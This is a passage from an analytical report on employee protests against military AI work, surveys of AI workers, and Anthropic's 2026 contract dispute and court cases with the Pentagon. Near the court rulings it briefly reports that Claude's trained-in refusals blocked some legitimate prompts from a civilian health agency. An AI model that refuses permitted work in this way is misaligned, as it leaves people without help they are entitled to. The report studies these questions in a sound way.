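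Whether other companies follow a refusal matters more than the motive behind it, because the Pentagon would have had trouble with the stages on targeting only if the remaining companies had refused too. A company's ethics board cannot make competitors refuse, but it could make their refusal more likely by publishing its reasons. Employees elsewhere could then ask their managers why they had accepted the same work.

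## Worker protests, and surveys of the people who build AI

Employees of AI companies have no seat on defence boards, but they have tried to change military AI through petitions, open letters and resignations. They know the technology as well as any board member, so their protests show what people inside a company can achieve without an advisory role. In Hirschman's terms, a petition is voice and a resignation is exit. Either one influences the armed forces only if it changes what the company does and that change makes a difference to the military.

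### Project Maven in 2018

Google won an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software for analysing drone footage. The contract, small by Google's standards, was probably the $17 million subcontract that Senator Warren mentioned in her letter about Schmidt.

Klare reports in *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* that by May 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the work. They feared that the military would use technology they had developed for civilians. "Google should not be in the business of war," they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several employees resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then announced that the company would not renew the contract. Soon afterwards, the company published its AI principles.

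Google declined to renew the contract rather than breaking it, which gave the Pentagon time to redistribute the work among other suppliers. Toh and Ayoub list Palantir and other technology companies alongside Google in the original pilot. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines the military's data sources and helps commanders analyse them.

Maven is now a "program of record", with its own long-term funding in the defence budget. It has also grown well beyond drone footage and now uses mobile phone locations, social media, and radar and infrared sensors that can see through cloud and darkness. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over most of Maven's work on images and maps. The Army has used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, and the military has used Maven's technology to identify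 targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024.

### What the Maven protest changed

The protest led Google to give up a contract it already held and made it wary of defence work for some time, but that caution did not last. Besides its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, Google had made its Gemini model available to three million Pentagon staff by April 2026, according to The Next Web.

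The protest also affected the Pentagon, though less directly. It was one reason officials asked the Defense Innovation Board for AI principles, which are the board's best-known advice. The protesters did more than any adviser to create the demand for those principles, though they had no seat on the board.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range strategy office, also funded a RAND Corporation survey of what engineers thought, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Ryseff wrote in the participant recruitment plan in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* that employee activism had directly affected the department.

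There is no sign that the protest reduced the use of AI in targeting. Maven might have grown faster with Google's engineers, but Toh and Ayoub record no setback after the company left. The Pentagon replaced Google and kept the programme, so this is the clearest case of substitution among the worker protests. The protest met the timing test because it came before Google's decision on renewal, but it did not stop or alter a military system.

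### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Employees at other companies did not win even the concession that Google made. In 2018 some Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that Google declined to pursue. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in October 2019. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued that working with the Pentagon would let the company take part in the debate about responsible use of new technology. Companies' advisory roles are usually defended with the same argument.

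In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees, at least 50 at first, asked the company to cancel a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, which display information over what a soldier sees. They objected that they had not signed up to develop weapons. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contract within days, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that protect democracies. Toh and Ayoub report that the contract, worth up to $22 billion, never produced an effective prototype and that the Army has since reassigned it to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Soldiers did not get Microsoft's headset because it worked poorly, not because of the protest.

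In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military organisations. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, a contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google kept the contract.

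### The letters of 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought workers at several companies together. By the evening of 26 February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a joint letter for limits on military AI, some of them anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The same day, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. A separate coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company urged those companies to refuse as well, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

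These workers had some support from senior people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would seek the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

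Google was meanwhile negotiating a deal of its own. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alex Turner describes trying to prevent it from inside the company. Turner wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, discussed the issue with Dean over lunch and messaged the chief executive. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. By Turner's account, nobody at Google evaluated the framework before the company signed. Turner did much of what a good adviser would do, but Google had no duty to reply.

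On 27 April hundreds of Google employees wrote to Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. They said that "these systems can centralize power" and that "they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web reported more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number at more than 600.

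The next day, the press reported that Google had signed. The letter therefore came too late to change the negotiations, although individual employees had been raising objections for two months. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military. About 1,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the company did not withdraw.

A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori and the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind in protest. Kirsch thought that Google had no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI and knew little about how the military deployed it, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on BBC interviews. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process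 that includes its AI principles.

The table compares the protests by what their signers asked for and what happened afterwards.

| Protest | Demand | Signers | Outcome for the company | Outcome for the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Leave the project | More than 4,000 | Did not renew its contract | Other firms continued; Maven grew |
| Microsoft, headsets, 2019 | Cancel the Army contract | At least 50 at first | Kept the contract | No effective prototype; Anduril took over |
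| Google DeepMind, 2024 | End military work | Nearly 200 | Kept its contracts | None known |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Adopt limits on military AI | More than 200 on the first evening | Both signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI then agreed to renegotiate parts | Access to both companies' models |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | About 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal | Access to Gemini on classified networks |

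### Did workers lose their leverage?

Google gave in to employee protests over military work in 2018 but refused to in 2026. The journalist Beatrice Nolan interviewed current and former employees who thought staff had lost much of their influence (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

Layoffs have made it riskier for employees to object. In 2018, skilled engineers could expect to find another good job quickly, and Google had to worry about losing them. Companies have since cut staff, partly to free up money for AI, and some managers think AI could replace engineers. Employees who are easier to replace have less leverage, as does a supplier when a rival offers a similar model.

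Google has also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said in May 2026 that many colleagues had not heard of the classified deal because managers never clearly announced it, and that some did not know about the letter either. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up, and that she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google. Google says staff have safe ways to raise concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation.

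Google's rivals were also ready to sign. When Google dropped Maven, its managers could present this as a decision about one project. But by April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing them. Google's managers could argue that refusing would expose the company to serious legal and commercial risk without keeping AI off classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering those networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

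Most of this evidence comes from people who opposed the deals. Laura Nolan had left Google before the closures she described, so she probably learned of them from others. The argument also relies heavily on Google's retreat in 2018, which may have been an exception. Microsoft's managers rejected their employees' demands in 2018 and 2019, before the recent layoffs, when engineers were highly sought after, so workers may never have had much leverage over large military contracts. Maven was a small contract that cost Google little to give up, while the Army headset contract could have been worth billions to Microsoft.

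The protests also differed in size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025, so the 1,000 people who eventually signed the April letter made up about 0.5% of its staff. The 2018 petition had four times as many signatures, when Alphabet had fewer than half as many employees. Fewer signatures could mean that people were afraid, had not heard about the letter or did not object to the deal. Managers could reasonably have worried less about the smaller protest even if engineers had been as hard to replace as in 2018.

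OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that staff still had some influence. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, a boycott by some ChatGPT customers and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott makes it impossible to say how much of this was due to employees. Google did not make such a concession when the pressure came mostly from its own staff.

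Some of Google's critics have lowered their aims accordingly. The DeepMind researcher wanted colleagues to use "the little leverage that exists" to make managers commit to more transparency. That would leave the deal in place, but staff could learn what the military does with their work, which they need to know to judge whether there is anything to protest. Turner's essay also discusses an objection that applies to every protest of this kind, that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed limits even if Google had adopted them.

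### How many AI workers object?

People choose whether to sign petitions, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to what the rest of the workforce thinks. Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out by emailing about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six US cities between March and May 2020. They received 160 responses. Of those who said how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and fewer than a quarter negative.

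The answers depended on the type of work. The researchers described one of five imaginary contracts to each participant and asked whether they would work on it. For a contract to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing. For a contract to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets, much like the project Microsoft employees had protested the year before, 42% were willing. But only 19 people answered that version, and eight said yes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds.

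People who disliked a battlefield contract most often chose to avoid working on the project, and some would have raised concerns with a superior. Very few considered resigning, joining a public protest or speaking out publicly. Managers may therefore see little open dissent even when many employees are uncomfortable. A company can also staff the project with willing employees, so private avoidance has almost no effect on what the military receives.

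The survey also asked about the AI principles that the Pentagon had adopted a few weeks earlier. Two-thirds of the respondents who answered had never heard of them. After receiving a link to the text, more than half said the principles did not change their willingness to work on Pentagon projects, and almost all the others said they became more willing. Reassuring a minority is a modest success for a document meant to win over engineers, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon used AI differently.

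Only 4% of the people contacted took part, and their views may have been unusual. RAND's larger survey in 2021 had the same problem, with 1,178 responses from software engineers and a response rate of 1.1%, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without human supervision. Many also had concerns about AI that recommends lethal force while a person makes the decision. ExecutiveGov reported that nearly 90% thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

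The survey answers suggest that most AI workers do not object to having the military as a customer. They object most strongly to particular uses, especially weapons that kill without human supervision, which Anthropic also wanted to rule out in its contract. Google's protesters in April 2026 went much further, asking the company to refuse all classified work, and probably spoke for a smaller group. They argued that a narrower limit would be impossible to verify because staff could not check how the military used their work on a classified network.

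The respondents to these surveys answered before ChatGPT, the 2026 dispute and the current Pentagon leadership, and no later poll seems to have asked AI workers the same questions. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, in which 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons but opposed deploying them, while 21% favoured deployment. In the same poll, 47% thought that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29% thought it was necessary for national security. AI workers may differ from the general public in either direction, so this poll cannot replace a newer survey of AI workers.

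### What the firms' executives say

Employees can object to military work, but executives decide whether to bid for it. Andrew Bowne, a US military lawyer, studied why AI companies accept or avoid Pentagon work. For his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), which became more widely available in 2025, he surveyed people with knowledge of business decisions at 111 firms, then interviewed 15 of them, including seven chief executives.

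Nobody in the survey disagreed that ethics in AI was important to their company. About 65% said their company was comfortable with the Pentagon using its product for lethal purposes, 11% said it was not, and the rest were neutral. None of the 15 interviewees called ethical concerns about military use an absolute "deal breaker", though one used the phrase for a contract that would have given the government unlimited rights to the company's software.

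One interviewee from a large firm would supply language translation or image recognition that the military could adapt, but probably would not build something with only a military use, and compared the difference to that between selling cars and selling tanks. Several people from start-ups said their firms would not provide technology for lethal use, even under human control. Others worried more about business than principle, since a reputation for lethal AI could drive away commercial customers.

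The sample may overstate how willing the AI industry as a whole is to work with the military. Bowne invited only companies whose products might be useful to the military, and more than three-quarters of those that responded had already worked for the Pentagon. A quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from it. Participants also knew the research was about how to make the Pentagon a better customer. Companies that had ruled out military work had little reason to reply.

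Even so, the findings help explain why protests at one company have so little effect on the military. The Pentagon needs only enough willing and capable companies to do each job. If the 11% in Bowne's survey who were uncomfortable with lethal use had refused, dozens of the surveyed firms would still have been available. Only a few companies make the most advanced general-purpose models, so a joint refusal by their employees would matter more. Workers tried to organise one with a joint letter in February 2026, but within about two months both Google and OpenAI had signed agreements with the Pentagon.

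## What happened when a supplier insisted on written limits

Staff at Google and OpenAI did not get the joint refusal they wanted, so Anthropic held out alone. Its dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test comparing advisory roles with enforceable terms, because officials offered the company a seat on an ethics board but refused the contract wording it asked for. The test is imperfect because Anthropic never took the seat, so nobody can say what it would have achieved there, and because two courts disagree about why the Pentagon punished the company.

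### Two years with the limits in place

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded the company its contract in July 2025.

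This history suggests that the Pentagon lost little by agreeing to the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits restrained anyone. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and no commander is publicly known to have dropped a plan because of either limit. Michael said that law and policy already barred both uses. If so, the Pentagon had given up only the freedom to change those rules later.

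In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop all but two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording.

Amodei's case was largely technical. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email on 15 January, he wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. A good technical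 adviser would have made much the same case, and Amodei made it directly to the official responsible.

On 9 January, five weeks after the emails began, Hegseth signed the order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic had therefore given its advice before the decision, though the Pentagon adopted the opposite policy for all its suppliers. There is no sign that Hegseth had read Amodei's arguments by then. But officials had already demanded the same terms from Anthropic in the autumn, so the order extended a position the Pentagon had held while hearing the company's objections.

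### The offer and the ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

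The Pentagon sent its final offer on the night of 25 February. Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon would acknowledge existing rules in writing. He also said that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would never promise a company in writing not to defend itself. A person familiar with the talks, quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*, said Anthropic saw the new wording as "escape hatches" that would let either side set the restrictions aside when it saw fit.

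Anthropic and the Pentagon described nearly the same limits on current use but disagreed about who could change them. Congress writes the surveillance laws, but Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, which a defence secretary can revise. Even without loopholes, a contract that only acknowledged these rules would have given Anthropic little, because it would not have protected against a revision of the directive.

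Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael wrote a four-page justification for the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days.

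That email is the best sign that a supplier's refusal had some effect on the text. In the autumn, officials had wanted to remove every restriction, but in March Michael was still exchanging drafts about two of them. The email doesn't show which side had made concessions, though, and no agreement followed.

### How long it took to replace Claude

In February, Anthropic was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which it had reached through a partnership with Palantir. Michael told CBS News that no company would remove software in use "until we have an alternative". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Claude by October. Replacing the supplier would therefore take about seven months.

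Anthropic's leverage depended on how hard Claude was to replace, so it was greatest in late February and shrank with each rival that joined the classified networks. Amodei also weakened it by repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting operations. The offer was responsible, since troops might be relying on the model, and an abrupt withdrawal would have confirmed the Pentagon's fears. But the offer also let officials reject the limits and keep using Claude until they had a substitute.

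If the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it could have let the contract end. The designation also put Anthropic's other business at risk. The company told the court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. A penalty that large also serves as a warning to other suppliers, whatever its purpose.

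### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The first, originally passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in federal court in San Francisco. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires disputes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

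Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. Michael's memo was direct evidence, since it attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have acted over the contract refusal alone. Lin rejected this, partly because government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, a risk that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed.

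The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's instructions had described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Lin held that a company arguing openly over contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and that its records did not show what milder measures it had considered.

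The technical evidence also favored Anthropic. On 17 March Michael told the court that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and warned only about future versions, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Lin also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, while calling the company a threat.

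However, Lin's ruling gave Anthropic no influence over military use. Her order protects a company from punishment for saying no in public, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept either limit. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law has a wider definition of risk, which covers the chance that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function.

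Katsas held that this definition doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what a government user asked. It made no difference to him that Anthropic could not access installed models, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too.

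In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The example shows that trained-in refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about the military, which used a separate version called Claude Gov.

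The majority also relied on a conversation about an operation abroad. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive mission, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the US operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence.

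This is a discouraging precedent for suppliers that hope to influence the military by asking questions. As far as the record shows, the executive did not stop or delay anything, yet the question became a reason to exclude the supplier. An adviser on a board can ask such questions as part of the job, but a supplier that asks them may look unreliable.

On free speech, the majority looked at the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic refused the term.

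Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

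| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" (2010 law) | "Any person" (2018 law) |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice lawful? | No | Yes; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| What happened to the designation? | Struck down | Upheld |

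Both readings of the law can be right because they concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile. Lin's evidence is stronger on the severity of the response, since refusing a contract term does not explain a ban on all commercial dealings with a company. But years of speeches had provoked no reaction, so the majority has the stronger evidence on the timing.

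If Lin is right about the motive, other suppliers might still obtain limits by bargaining quietly, but if the majority is right, insisting on the limit was the trigger. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could apply to all of them.

### The request for a rehearing

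On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

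Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the petition, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They argued that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" because no other court can review exclusions under the 2018 law (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had backed Anthropic in court, similarly complained that the decision created uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Its members sell to the government and have an interest in a narrow law, but they would also have to decide whether to risk asking for a limit.

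On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to predict from. Lin's ruling remains in effect, but it does not put Claude back on military networks, because the exclusion under the 2018 law still stands.

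### What the other suppliers obtained

OpenAI, xAI and Google all reached agreements for classified work in the months around the dispute. A limit that a company announces may not be in its contract, and a contract term may leave the customer to decide when it applies.

| Supplier | Limit sought or announced | Who decides whether a use is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms until 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | The contract set the limit, but Anthropic could not see the use |
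| Anthropic, Pentagon's final offer | Acknowledgement of existing law and policy | The Pentagon, in Anthropic's reading |
| OpenAI | Three "red lines" on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | The company reviews proposed uses, but has not said whether a refusal is final |
| Google | Wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon; Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions |
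| xAI | No public limit comparable to Anthropic's | The Pentagon |

The wording on weapons in Google's contract states an aim, not a binding limit. It describes how the two sides expect the Pentagon to use Gemini. Another clause denies Google a veto, so the Pentagon decides if the two disagree. The word "appropriate" also leaves the amount of oversight open, as it does in Directive 3000.09.

OpenAI said it had won the protections Anthropic wanted, and its red lines covered similar ground. After criticism from staff and customers, the company agreed to renegotiate parts of the deal, a small success for outside pressure on contract wording. The Pentagon may have found changes easier to accept because OpenAI had already signed, so officials could make them without seeming to give in to a refusal.

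In a memo to staff on 27 February, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his judgement needs discounting. But it raises the practical question of whether the supplier or the customer can change a technical safeguard. Michael held that the Pentagon's safeguards must override the company's. If a contract gives the military that power, officials can require a version of the model without the refusals the company trained into it.

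Hegseth's remark that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" describes these outcomes fairly well. None of the three companies is known to have obtained the right to stop a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Anthropic had something closer to that right for two years, but only while nobody in the Pentagon's leadership objected.

### Limits that a supplier cannot check

Even Anthropic's old terms would have been hard to enforce. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit", since the company could neither block a forbidden use nor see one. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores or the prompts. To sue over a breach, it would have had to learn about it from a journalist, a whistleblower or the Pentagon.

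This problem became real during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. A US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon's Maven system, which helped select targets in the war, reportedly ran on Claude. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Press accounts have blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI, so Claude may have had little to do with it. Since a human made the decision, the strike would probably not have breached Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare. The limit addressed the most extreme use but not the more common risk that people trust a machine's suggestions too much.

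Microsoft was better placed than Anthropic when it cut off services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. The unit stored its recordings of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, so the company could review the account and switch off particular services. Anthropic could not switch off its model, which ran inside the Pentagon's classified systems. Microsoft also kept the rest of its business with Israel's defence ministry and faced nothing like a supply-chain designation.

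Microsoft used a written term to stop a service that a military unit was using, though the unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere. No advisory board described here has publicly done the same.

A written limit could work better if the contract also let someone check compliance. For example, the supplier and the Pentagon could agree on an inspector with a security clearance, keep logs that the inspector may read, and specify what happens after a breach. Even without such terms, a limit has some force because military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who wants to break one may have to overcome their objections. How much force it has depends on those lawyers, who work for the Pentagon.

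### Who should set the limits?

Michael's main argument was about democratic control. He told CBS News that one private company could not set the US military's rules, and that if the military used AI unlawfully, "that's on us". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but neither has such control over Anthropic's managers, who might one day want limits that most people would dislike. A company could refuse to support a war it thought unjust, or demand concessions in the middle of a war.

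The Pentagon also made the practical argument that a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations, and the two sides could have met this objection by agreeing on the exceptions in advance. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was closer to the operational veto he feared than Amodei's public description of "high-level usage areas" implied.

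Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military depends on. Lawfare describes a related government worry that Anthropic might build its private moral views into Claude as undisclosed guardrails. This is the hardest of the Pentagon's concerns to dismiss, because nobody can yet determine a large model's full behaviour from its code, and it applies equally to suppliers that signed.

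The argument for Anthropic's side starts with a seller's ordinary freedom to set terms, since the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic also knows things about its model that the customer doesn't. Few people would accuse an engine maker of dictating air strategy if it warned that its engine would fail above a certain altitude. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was similar, because it concerned what Claude could do reliably at the time.

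The surveillance limit is harder to defend as product safety. Claude might over-collect, as Amodei said, but the more basic objection was that the law had not caught up with AI that can piece together a person's life from scattered data. That is a political judgement about what should be legal, which Anthropic was entitled to make about its own product but which would have to come from Congress to apply to everyone.

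The democratic argument is also weaker than it appears, because "any lawful use" does not leave every question to elected lawmakers. Where Congress has passed no law, the Pentagon decides for itself what to allow, and officials can make those decisions in secret. The 17 former officials pointed out that the Pentagon had neither explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance nor reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to keep its military use of AI within international law. The Pentagon could object to a supplier's veto in principle without wanting either use. But a supplier's limit does the most good where Congress has passed no law, which is also where the public has had the least say.

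Both sides' arguments depend on the number of suppliers. If many companies are capable, one firm's refusal takes no power from elected government, but it also protects nobody, because the military can buy the same service from a competitor. If only three or four companies can supply the best models and all of them refuse, their limit would constrain the Pentagon, and Michael's objection to unelected executives would be much stronger. Congress could avoid that problem by passing a law that prohibits the same two uses for every supplier and gives inspectors access to classified systems, since its members answer to voters.
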